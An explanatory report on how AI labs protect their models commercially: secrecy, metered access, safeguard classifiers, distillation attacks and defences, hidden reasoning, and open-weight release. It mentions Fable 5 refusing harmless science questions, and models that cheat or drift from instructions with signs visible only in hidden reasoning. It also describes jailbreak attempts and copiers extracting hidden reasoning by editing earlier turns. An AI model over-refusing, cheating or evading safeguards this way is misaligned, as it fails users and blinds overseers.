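Labs can keep more of their methods secret by publishing less. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, partly by imposing a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. In October 2025, The Information reported that Meta had added a further review for papers from FAIR, its long-established research laboratory. These accounts rely heavily on unnamed staff, and both companies still publish a lot of research. But the reports fit what the theory predicts for a lab that has started to earn money from its methods. Google also has a particular reason for caution, because competitors used the transformer after it published the design.

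Delaying publication can protect a developer almost as well as never publishing. If rivals need six months to find a technique themselves, a six-month embargo protects most of its commercial value while letting the researchers take credit for it later. A complete ban would probably hurt recruitment more than a delay, because researchers build their reputations on published work. If Contigiani and colleagues are right about what motivates inventors, people who have nothing to show other employers may also work less hard. Withholding research also disadvantages outside researchers, as the section on scrutiny discusses.

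### Theft and break-ins

Staff might get at a lab's secrets by recording private meetings. On October 9, 2026, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

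In the other case, a security startup called Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, through another company's software, and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said that the weights, its source code and users' conversations had stayed safe. It also said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's programme for reporting security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026) covers the dispute.

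Neither incident is known to have exposed any weights, which is mildly reassuring, but a lab can guard one large file more closely than everything its staff say and write. Staff discuss training methods and plans in conference rooms and internal messages, and a rival could learn a good deal from these discussions without obtaining the weights. Known cases are also a poor guide to how often theft happens. A company may never notice that someone has copied a file, and Searle points out that firms that do notice have reputational reasons to keep quiet.

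### How long secrecy can hold

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the pioneers of generative AI can protect their innovations well from imitators, mainly through secrecy and tacit knowledge. But they also argue that neither secrecy nor formal intellectual property is likely to keep innovative new firms out for long.

These claims are compatible because secrecy may stop a rival from reproducing a particular model, but the rival can still train another one that does much the same job. Azoulay and colleagues compare AI developers with drug companies, which protect their discoveries with both patents and secrecy but still face competitors that sell different drugs of the same class. Universities teach the scientific principles behind AI models, so a well-funded newcomer does not start from nothing.

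Secrecy may also protect developers less over time. Azoulay and colleagues call their conclusion guarded because know-how will spread as more people learn it and move between firms. For example, when Musk founded xAI in 2023, OpenAI and Google were already keeping their best methods secret. About two years later, xAI had a competing model and had sued to protect secrets of its own.

"Tight" is also a rather coarse description of a developer's position. It fits the weights, as long as nobody steals them, and the craft of training, as long as few people have mastered it, but ideas about architecture spread quickly once anyone outside the lab hears of them. A developer that depends only on a clever design is therefore in much the same position as EMI was with its scanner.

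Secrecy mostly delays competitors. The section on the spread of capabilities covers how long that delay lasts in practice. Azoulay and colleagues expect a more lasting advantage to come from complementary assets, starting with the computers needed to train models and run them for paying customers.

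## Selling access while keeping the model

Most frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, sell access to their models and keep the weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-documented example because it published detailed accounts in autumn 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

### How metered access earns a return

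Customers mostly pay by the token, which is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists November 2026 prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written for the company's most capable generally available model. Rereading text the model has already processed costs $0.20 per million tokens. Customers can pay double for answers up to 2.5 times as fast, or 10% extra to keep the work on computers in the United States.

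Charging by usage lets the lab earn more from customers who use the model more, even if it doesn't know what they use it for. Gambardella and colleagues described a difficulty for inventors of technologies with many uses, who must watch for infringers in every industry. A lab that rents out its model avoids this difficulty because every use passes through computers that the lab or its partners control.

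Small differences in listed prices can matter a lot. Suppose a coding job requires a model to read 2 million tokens and write 100,000. At the full rates listed in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026), the job costs $20 with Fable 5.2 and $25 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the model has already seen 90% of the text it reads, the bills fall to about $6 and $8.80, ignoring any charge for storing the text. These lower rates matter for AI agents, which reread a lot of text as they work through long tasks in many steps.

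In Winter's algebra, a seller earns the price minus the cost on each unit it sells, for as long as its lead lasts. A copy of an ordinary computer program costs almost nothing to supply, but every answer from an AI model uses computing time. A lab can therefore lose money despite a clear lead and enormous sales.

*Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. Revenue reached $16.95 billion in the third quarter, and MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of this came from tokens and a smaller part from subscriptions. *Anthropic, First Read* (Collins, 2026) points out that these figures include the full value of sales through cloud companies. They therefore look too high beside those of a lab that counts only its own share.

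Keeping the weights also lets the lab check requests for misuse, change its terms or withdraw the model. Anthropic did all three in June 2026, when it launched Fable 5 with automatic checks on requests, began storing business customers' traffic for 30 days, and soon afterwards suspended the model because of US export controls. It later restored access. A developer that had published the weights could not have cut off access to comply with the controls.

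Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* that the labs will also struggle to lock customers in, because a company can change its AI supplier by editing a setting in its software. They think open-weight models limit what the labs can charge. When they wrote, the most-used Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million tokens written, and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. Even so, many customers were evidently willing to pay more than 20 times as much for a better model.

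### The six complementary assets

If customers can switch so easily, a lab needs something besides the model to keep its profits. Azoulay and colleagues name six complementary assets that could help: computing power, the ability to serve a model to many users, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and improvement through use. They expected the market to have few competitors because large firms control these assets. Most of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and later evidence supports some of the six better than others.

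Computing has become even more important than they suggested. Their example of a huge investment was Meta's plan to own 350,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $10 billion, by the end of 2024. By November 2026, Anthropic alone had promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That is about 13 years of its revenue at the third-quarter rate.

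But Anthropic buys much of its computing from other companies, including Amazon and Google, and Google trains competing models. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing and went from an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before to a loss of $567 million. In Teece's terms, chips look like a generic asset, which any lab should be able to hire on ordinary terms, but a shortage changes those terms. Garicano and Saa-Requejo trace the shortage to one advanced production process at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. AI chips used 9% of its output in 2025 and are projected to use 60% in 2026. They expect chip designers, chipmakers and memory suppliers to take much of the profit, and Anthropic's third-quarter results fit this well.

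They also compare the labs to EMI, which they think failed because it put all its scanner revenue into staying ahead. EMI's weak sales and service network mattered at least as much, but their warning about research costs is reasonable.

Serving a model requires computers and the skill to run them reliably. Azoulay and colleagues cite an informal estimate that running ChatGPT for a week might cost more than training GPT-4 did. Capacity was still a problem in June 2026, when Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for two weeks and then charge extra for it until it had enough computers. A newcomer with an equally good model would face the same problem, though it could get help from the cloud companies. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

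Safety procedures can attract some customers and put off others. Azoulay and colleagues thought that a lab with proven safeguards might gain regulators' trust, and that strict rules could strengthen the firms already in the lead. Safeguards allowed Anthropic to sell Fable 5, which it considered too dangerous to release without them. But *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a review of a later Claude model, mentions customers' complaints about Fable 5's refusals to answer harmless science questions and its 30-day storage of data. A rival with looser safeguards might win some of these customers.

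Leading on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, has given developers little protection from competitors. Anthropic's product pages rely partly on other companies' tests, such as FrontierCode, a coding test from the software company Cognition. On FrontierCode's second version, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4%. Given such results, a customer can choose a different supplier for each kind of work. Anthropic chose which tests to show, so the results are weak evidence about which model is best overall, but they do show that the three labs are close enough to compete.

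Private data is valuable, but much of it belongs to customers. Azoulay and colleagues worried mainly that only rich firms could afford licences for copyrighted training material. By July 2026 businesses were also arguing about their own information. Fortune (2026) reported a warning from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that AI labs were taking companies' know-how. Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, said business customers were "livid" with their AI suppliers. Fortune noted that both men sell products that benefit from this fear. Anthropic says it does not train models on the traffic it stores for safety checks. Garicano and Saa-Requejo write that business contracts usually forbid labs to train on customers' data.

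Those contracts also limit how much a model can learn from its users. Google used what it learned from searches to improve its results, which attracted more searches. Azoulay and colleagues thought it was too early to say whether AI models would benefit similarly, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo think coding is one of the areas where this is more likely. Yet Forlini recounts that OpenAI's Codex gained ground in 2026 on Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, which had an early lead, by charging less. Claude Code may still have improved by learning from its users, but not enough to outweigh the difference in price.

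Observers disagree about how many competitors are left. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described OpenAI and Anthropic as a duopoly. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that the top group may include five to seven labs, counting Google, Meta, SpaceX and Chinese developers of open-weight models. Even seven is few for such a large market, so Azoulay and colleagues were broadly right about concentration, although the labs still compete hard on price.

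### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, it had already found thousands that the software's makers did not know about. Such a model can help defenders repair programs and attackers break into them.

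Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to companies and organisations that maintain important software. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic later added about 150 more in over fifteen countries. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, but promised up to $100 million in free use. The free use probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because its price was probably above the cost of running the model. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

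A lab that restricts access gives up most of its potential customers. In return, it can learn how people use a powerful model before selling it widely, and it gains influential users. These are plausible commercial benefits, but they don't show that Anthropic restricted the model for commercial reasons, a question discussed later.

Project Glasswing used the model's lead time for defence. Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread soon, possibly to developers less committed to safety. If defenders repaired the most important programs first, later models would find fewer flaws to exploit. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that OpenAI also gave unrestricted versions of its strongest hacking-capable models only to approved researchers, governments and companies.

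### Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 Anthropic began selling a model of this class to everyone, releasing one underlying model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and approved users got Claude Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards removed.

| Models | Release | Price per million tokens, read / written |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (approved users only) | April 2026 | $25 / $125 |
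| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | $10 / $50 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | $10 / $50 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 / $40 |

Fable's main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. The launch version checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation attempts. If a classifier flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user received a notice. According to Anthropic, more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch.

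Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any request) and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks ruling out such tricks is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them.

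Anthropic deliberately made the safeguards too broad. At first, Fable passed most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, to the weaker model. Anthropic said this let it release the model sooner, and it later narrowed the biology checks. Security teams and life scientists whose work is blocked by the checks can apply for fewer restrictions.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the same basic price for Mythos as for Fable, so approved users get a more useful model for the same money. Companies that sell limited and full versions of a product often charge more for the full one, but the Fable–Mythos split does not do this. Approved users do have to show who they are and what they need the model for, which a lab selling dangerous capabilities has good reason to ask.

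The price of this class of model fell by 68% between April and November. Competition probably explains some of the fall, since Fable 5.2 cost 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, but lower running costs may explain some of it too. Anthropic also cut the price of rereading text by 75% in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### Keeping the best model in-house

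Falling prices make it more attractive for a lab not to sell access to its best model at all. The lab could instead use the model to build software, design drugs or speed up its own AI research, and sell only the results.

In July 2026 Big Technology argued that a lab's best choice depends on the size of its lead. A lab far ahead of its rivals should sell access at a high price. If several labs are level, access is worth little and the labs make their money from products built on the models. A lab with a narrow lead might do best to keep its strongest model and use it to build products that competitors cannot yet match. Its lead will soon disappear, but customers may stay with the products.

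A small example with made-up numbers shows how this could work. A lab plans for the next 24 months. If it sells access, it earns $1 billion a month while it leads and $0.1 billion a month after rivals catch up. With a lead of L months, its total profit in billions is

1 × L + 0.1 × (24 − L) = 2.4 + 0.9L.

If the lab keeps the model, it spends three months building products and then earns $0.5 billion a month for 21 months, or $10.5 billion in total. If rivals catch up before the products are ready, they launch similar ones, and the lab earns $0.1 billion a month, or $2.1 billion in total.

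| Length of lead | Profit from selling access | Profit from internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $13.2 billion | $10.5 billion |
| 9 months | $10.5 billion | $10.5 billion |
| 6 months | $7.8 billion | $10.5 billion |
| 3 months | $5.1 billion | $10.5 billion |
| 1 month | $3.3 billion | $2.1 billion |

Internal use earns more than selling access when the lab's lead is at least three months but less than nine. This result depends on customers staying with the lab's products after rivals have equally good models. If product profits also fell to $0.1 billion a month at that point, internal use would earn only $3.3 billion from a six-month lead, far less than selling access. The success of Codex against Claude Code suggests that customers do switch between AI products.

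Labs can also both sell access and build products, because using a model does not use it up. Limited computing power forces some trade-off between the two, but the main reason to withhold a model is to stop competitors from building the same products with it. In the example with a six-month lead, withholding the model is more profitable only if selling access would eliminate more than $7.8 billion, or about three-quarters, of the $10.5 billion in product profits.

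A real lead may also be too short for a developer to build a product, let alone attract customers who will stay. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and about two months later Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which beat it on most of the tests Anthropic published.

Labs that withheld their best models would lose a lot of revenue. According to Big Technology, this would probably wreck their API income just as they were preparing to sell shares. Most of Anthropic's $16.95 billion in third-quarter revenue came from tokens, and it needs that money for its computing contracts. But a lab that withheld only its best model would lose less than its full token revenue, because it could still sell the others. Anthropic recommends the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. The lab would lose the customers who need the best model, and some of the rest might follow them to a competitor.

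Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the idea in an interview that Big Technology quoted. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, and he called the concentration of power through AI "terrifying". His company earns money by selling access, so his principles matched his interests. The statement does not bind OpenAI if the two later conflict.

In practice, labs already both sell access to their models and use them for their own work. Anthropic's scientists used Mythos 5 to design proteins that might become drugs. They found strong candidates for 9 of the 14 targets they tried, and the company is investigating these candidates itself. Anthropic's security product, Claude Security, runs on Mythos 5.2, while a competing security company must apply for permission to use that model. AI also writes over 90% of Anthropic's own code. The company had an unreleased research version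 of Claude as well, but it was not extraordinarily capable. It took 11 days to put a famous mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check, and a team of 1,000 agents running on Fable 5.2 later did this in 30 hours.

### When control helps safety

A lab that sells access has a commercial reason to guard its weights, and guarding them also keeps the safeguards in place. Fable's customers can't run it without classifiers, as they could with a model they had downloaded. Blocking distillation protects Anthropic's sales and also makes it harder for others to build a similar model without safeguards. If a serious flaw turns up after release, the lab can fix it for every user at once.

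The two interests conflict when safeguards annoy paying customers. In June 2026 Anthropic required 30-day storage of all traffic on models of the Mythos class, because stored records help it spot attacks spread over many requests. Some businesses have agreements that suppliers will keep none of their data, and they objected. Anthropic is developing a system that would run the safety checks on data held by the customer. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no storage. To keep these customers, Anthropic has given up some of its ability to detect misuse, though it may be right that they are low-risk.

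Commercial pressure can also favour caution. Anthropic accepted overly broad safeguards in June because they allowed it to start selling sooner. But once a model is on sale and competitors offer something similar, each mistaken refusal costs money, so the pressure favours narrower checks. Narrower checks need not be weaker if the lab has learned to tell a vaccine researcher from a would-be poisoner.

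Restricting how customers use a model does not restrict the lab that owns it. When Fable 5 came out, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard complained that Anthropic would let its own staff use its top model for advanced AI research while hindering others who tried. Willison (2026) quotes his warning that this would widen an imbalance of power. Howard wanted more people to be able to do AI research, and did not want it to slow down. He argued that a lab worried about the pace of AI research should not use its own best model to speed it up. A lab that kept such a model entirely in-house would avoid misuse by customers, but it could keep using the model itself, and no customers or competitors would be in a position to notice if something went wrong.

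## Copying a model through its answers, and how labs defend against it

A lab that sells access to a model can keep the weights secret, but it has to give customers the model's answers. Rivals can train their own models on those answers, a practice called distillation, and the lab cannot rule this out without giving up its customers.

### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. The student's developer picks an area to improve, such as programming, sends the teacher questions about it and discards the poor answers. It then trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time. If the student gives probability p to the token that the teacher actually wrote, its error on that token is

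−log p,

which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total error, so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

Copying a model through its answers can take only a few thousand of them. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with another OpenAI model and assembling 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on these examples. Reuters found this case in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because developers could get repeated use out of one expensive query.

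A lab can also have another company's model grade answers against a scoring guide, then train its own model on the scores. DeepSeek did this with Claude, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

The student's developer never receives the teacher's weights, training data or code, and usually can't see the probabilities the teacher gave to tokens it didn't choose. A lab that distils its own model can see these probabilities, so it can learn more from each answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group set up by leading AI companies, points out in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that the student's quality also depends on how many answers its developer collects and how much computing power the developer has.

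A student model that only imitates its teacher is unlikely to surpass it, but one that is also trained by trial and error may find solutions its teacher never wrote. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

A model's safeguards mostly do not carry over to a copy trained on its answers. Fable's classifiers, for example, are separate from the model, so the copy cannot learn them from Fable's answers. Fable itself also refuses some requests, but whoever trains the copy can leave those refusals out of the training data.

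### How much copying there has been

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, computer vision |
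| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |

Collecting 16 million answers is cheap by industry standards. If the average answer ran to 2,000 tokens, they would contain 32 billion tokens and cost $800,000 at Claude Opus 4.6's price of $25 per million, plus the cost of the questions. OpenAI and Google also reported attacks that month, and Google described one involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

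In a joint advisory on distillation published on September 8, 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their strategy. The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it left out the cost of the copied data.

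Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. The main accusation still matches Anthropic's, though the agencies may have relied partly on the labs' own reports.

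Accounts differ on how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, conceded in April that the copies lacked the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

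The number of exchanges a developer collected does not show how much they improved its model. DeepSeek, probably the best known of the accused companies, accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted. It may have copied mainly from other labs, needed few examples or learned most of its methods some other way.

### Theft or standard practice

When American officials raised distillation at talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. After the September advisory, the Chinese foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", as Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*.

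Anthropic acknowledges that frontier labs routinely distil their own models, training smaller, cheaper versions on the larger models' answers. When DeepSeek published its R1 model in 2025, it also released six small models trained on R1's answers, and R1's licence allowed anyone else to train models that way.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended distillation in an August 2026 essay that also argued for open release. He wanted to protect "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe", according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it has more to gain from this principle than they do.

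Those labs would also find the principle awkward to reject, because they trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The judge in that case had already ruled that training a model on books could be fair use.

The labs have a better argument against how the copiers got access. A company that opens thousands of accounts under false names is deceiving the seller, whatever it does with the answers. Zuckerberg's principle doesn't cover this, because it doesn't specify what someone may do in order to observe.

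### What the law forbids

The clearest prohibitions are in contracts. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict it unless the company gives permission. But a contract binds only those who agree to it, and a Chinese developer that buys access from a reseller may never have agreed to the lab's terms. An American lab would also struggle to enforce a judgment against that developer in China.

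No American statute clearly bans distillation. American copyright law is little help because it protects only works with a human author. Trade-secret law lets rivals study a product but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, so using fake accounts could count against a rival. Still, a lab would find it hard to argue that answers it sells to the public are secret. Hidden reasoning, discussed below, may be a better candidate for trade-secret protection because the lab takes steps to conceal it.

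The White House considers existing computer fraud and trade secret laws insufficient against large-scale distillation, according to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved without objection, would create a public list of companies that extract models' capabilities.

Critics quoted by 何 object that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. Labs write those terms and can change them at any time, so a company could face federal sanctions for breaking a private rule. The critics would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, require a public summary of the evidence against each company on the list, and protect safety research. Narrowing the bill this way is sensible because it targets the deception and leaves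 the standard technique alone.

Congress had still not passed the bill in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. A separate bipartisan bill would have the federal government write guidance on defending against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The government could also put the accused companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to them, but it had not done so by mid-October (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). For now the labs depend mostly on their own defences.

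### Hiding the reasoning

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This text is especially useful to anyone trying to copy the model because it shows how the model reached the answer, so labs often hide it or show customers only a summary.

Preventing copying was one of several reasons labs gave for hiding a model's reasoning. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the model's reasoning. OpenAI hoped to read the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating its user. It thought this would work only if it did not train the model to make its reasoning presentable, and it did not want to show customers unpolished reasoning.

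By 2026 OpenAI was putting more weight on misuse. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a group that had been tricking the company's models into reproducing their hidden reasoning since early July. OpenAI said it protects this reasoning because it can contain information that the model withheld from its final answer, and because it helps others reproduce the model's capabilities. In November the company reported an experiment in which student models trained on the exact reasoning did better on coding and defensive security tasks than those trained on summaries.

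Anthropic ran a similar comparison, which 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. Student models trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while those trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore made the copy noticeably worse, but the summaries were still enough to train a capable coding model.

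Both labs tightened their protection in autumn 2026. On Anthropic's newest models, recently opened API accounts can no longer edit what Claude wrote earlier in a conversation, which copiers had done to extract its reasoning. OpenAI drops the hidden reasoning if a customer changes an earlier message. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, as O’Shei (2026) reported in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that the amount of data harvested from Claude fell by around 90 to 99%.

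These figures probably make the defences look more effective than they are. OpenAI measured the attacks that its own testers tried, and Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects. Still, if distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up, their progress should slow over the coming months. If it doesn't, the people who told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several were probably right, unless the copiers have switched to less protected models, as Anthropic warns they may.

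Preventing copying improves safety most when the skills are dangerous, such as hacking. Anthropic accuses Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) of copying the cyber capabilities of leading American models, and says that developers have released distilled models without matching safeguards. Military use is another concern. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

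Hiding the reasoning also makes unsafe behavior harder to detect. O'Shei argues that customers who run AI agents need to see the reasoning because it often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions. Without it, they may notice only after the agent has deleted something. Outside researchers lose evidence too. A model that cheats on a task may produce a normal-looking answer and reveal the cheating only in its reasoning, and a researcher who gets a summary of that reasoning can't tell what the summary left out.

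When a lab hides a model's reasoning, the lab can still read all of it but outsiders can't, so they depend more on what the lab tells them. A lab could reduce this dependence by showing the full text to vetted researchers who agree not to train models on it, and fear of copying would be a weak reason to refuse.

### Checking who the customers are

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Copiers get around the ban through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it.

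A regional ban on its own therefore does little to stop a well-funded developer. It mostly keeps out people who follow the rules, including Chinese researchers who might want to test Claude for faults. It may also push ordinary users towards resellers, which would leave the lab unable to tell who is using its model.

Identity checks make the ban harder to evade. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes copiers had exploited most often. Of the defences, these checks probably help safety most directly, because criminals seeking help with a cyberattack also want to hide their identity. But they can discourage outside scrutiny, because researchers registered under their real names may hesitate to publish something that could lead to them losing access.

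### Detecting copiers and changing the answers

Copiers tend to send huge numbers of similar requests about a few valuable skills, often from accounts that act together. Anthropic looks for these patterns and shares what it finds with other labs and cloud companies. It has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. The same methods can expose a hacker who spreads a job over many accounts, so detection usually improves safety as well as protecting the lab's sales.

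Safety researchers can look like copiers because they also send thousands of similar prompts to see how often a model misbehaves. When attacks are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag more harmless requests than real attacks. Anthropic's classifier for attempts to extract reasoning wrongly flags fewer than 1 harmless request in 1,000. If the true rate is close to that limit and 1 request in 10,000 is a real attempt, then out of a million requests the classifier would flag about 1,000 harmless ones and at most 100 real attempts. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, so some honest customers pay for answers they do not get.

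Turning copiers away also costs the lab money. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens, a real but fairly small sacrifice. Even at $50 per million, the price of tokens written by Fable 5.1, each trillion tokens would bring in $50 million, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

The three American agencies recommend a more troubling defence, which is to subtly alter answers when a lab suspects copying. This could spoil the copier's training data without alerting it to switch accounts. But an honest customer wrongly suspected of copying would also get worse answers without knowing it, and a safety researcher might publish results based on altered answers that ordinary customers never see. Openly refusing to answer is much safer, because the person can complain or go elsewhere.

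### Releasing the model later

Copiers react quickly to new models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. Only three months after Claude Fable 5 first went on sale, the American agencies accused Moonshot of using Fable 5's answers to train its Kimi K3 model.

A lab can delay copying by waiting to sell a model to the public. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but the restriction also kept the model's answers from most would-be copiers for about two months.

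Delaying the sale of access does much more for safety than for profit. Suppose a copier needs six months of access to produce a good imitation. If the lab starts selling in September instead of June, the copy arrives in March instead of December. Defenders gain three months to repair their software, but the lab still has only six months of sales before the copy appears. Rivals who train their own models have also had three more months to catch up. Unless the lab can profit from using the model itself in the meantime, it has little commercial reason to wait.

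## Why some developers give their weights away

Anthropic and OpenAI work hard to stop rivals from learning from their models' answers. Yet Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and even OpenAI have published the weights of some of their models, which lets rivals copy those models exactly. A developer that does this gives up most of what it could have earned by selling access to the model. If the decision is commercial, the developer must expect to make money in some other way.

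Economists met the same puzzle in software, where companies such as IBM paid staff to write code for Linux, a free operating system. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, in *The Economics of Technology Sharing* (2005), compared this to giving away razors in order to sell blades. Publishing pays if

G > L,

where G is the extra profit a company makes on everything else it sells, and L is the profit it gives up on the thing it publishes. Suppose publishing a model would bring either of two companies an extra $0.5 billion from cloud computing. The market leader could have earned $3 billion by selling access to its model, so publishing would cost it $2.5 billion overall. A company with a weaker model could have earned only $0.2 billion from access, so it would come out $0.3 billion ahead. Lerner and Tirole likewise thought that firms whose product lagged behind the leader's would be the most tempted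 to publish.

### How a free model can earn money

Nvidia publishes its own models, which companies including Uber and Zoom use to build features and analyse data, according to CNN's *Meta just picked a side in a big debate* (2026). Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI models run on, so it gains when people use more AI, whoever made the model. It probably also prefers thousands of customers running free models to a few giant labs that can bargain over prices or, like Google, design their own chips.

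This strategy works only if people buy the complementary product from the company that gave the model away. Nvidia can count on that because it dominates its market. Alibaba rents out computers through its cloud business, but its position is weaker because anyone can run its Qwen models on Amazon's computers instead.

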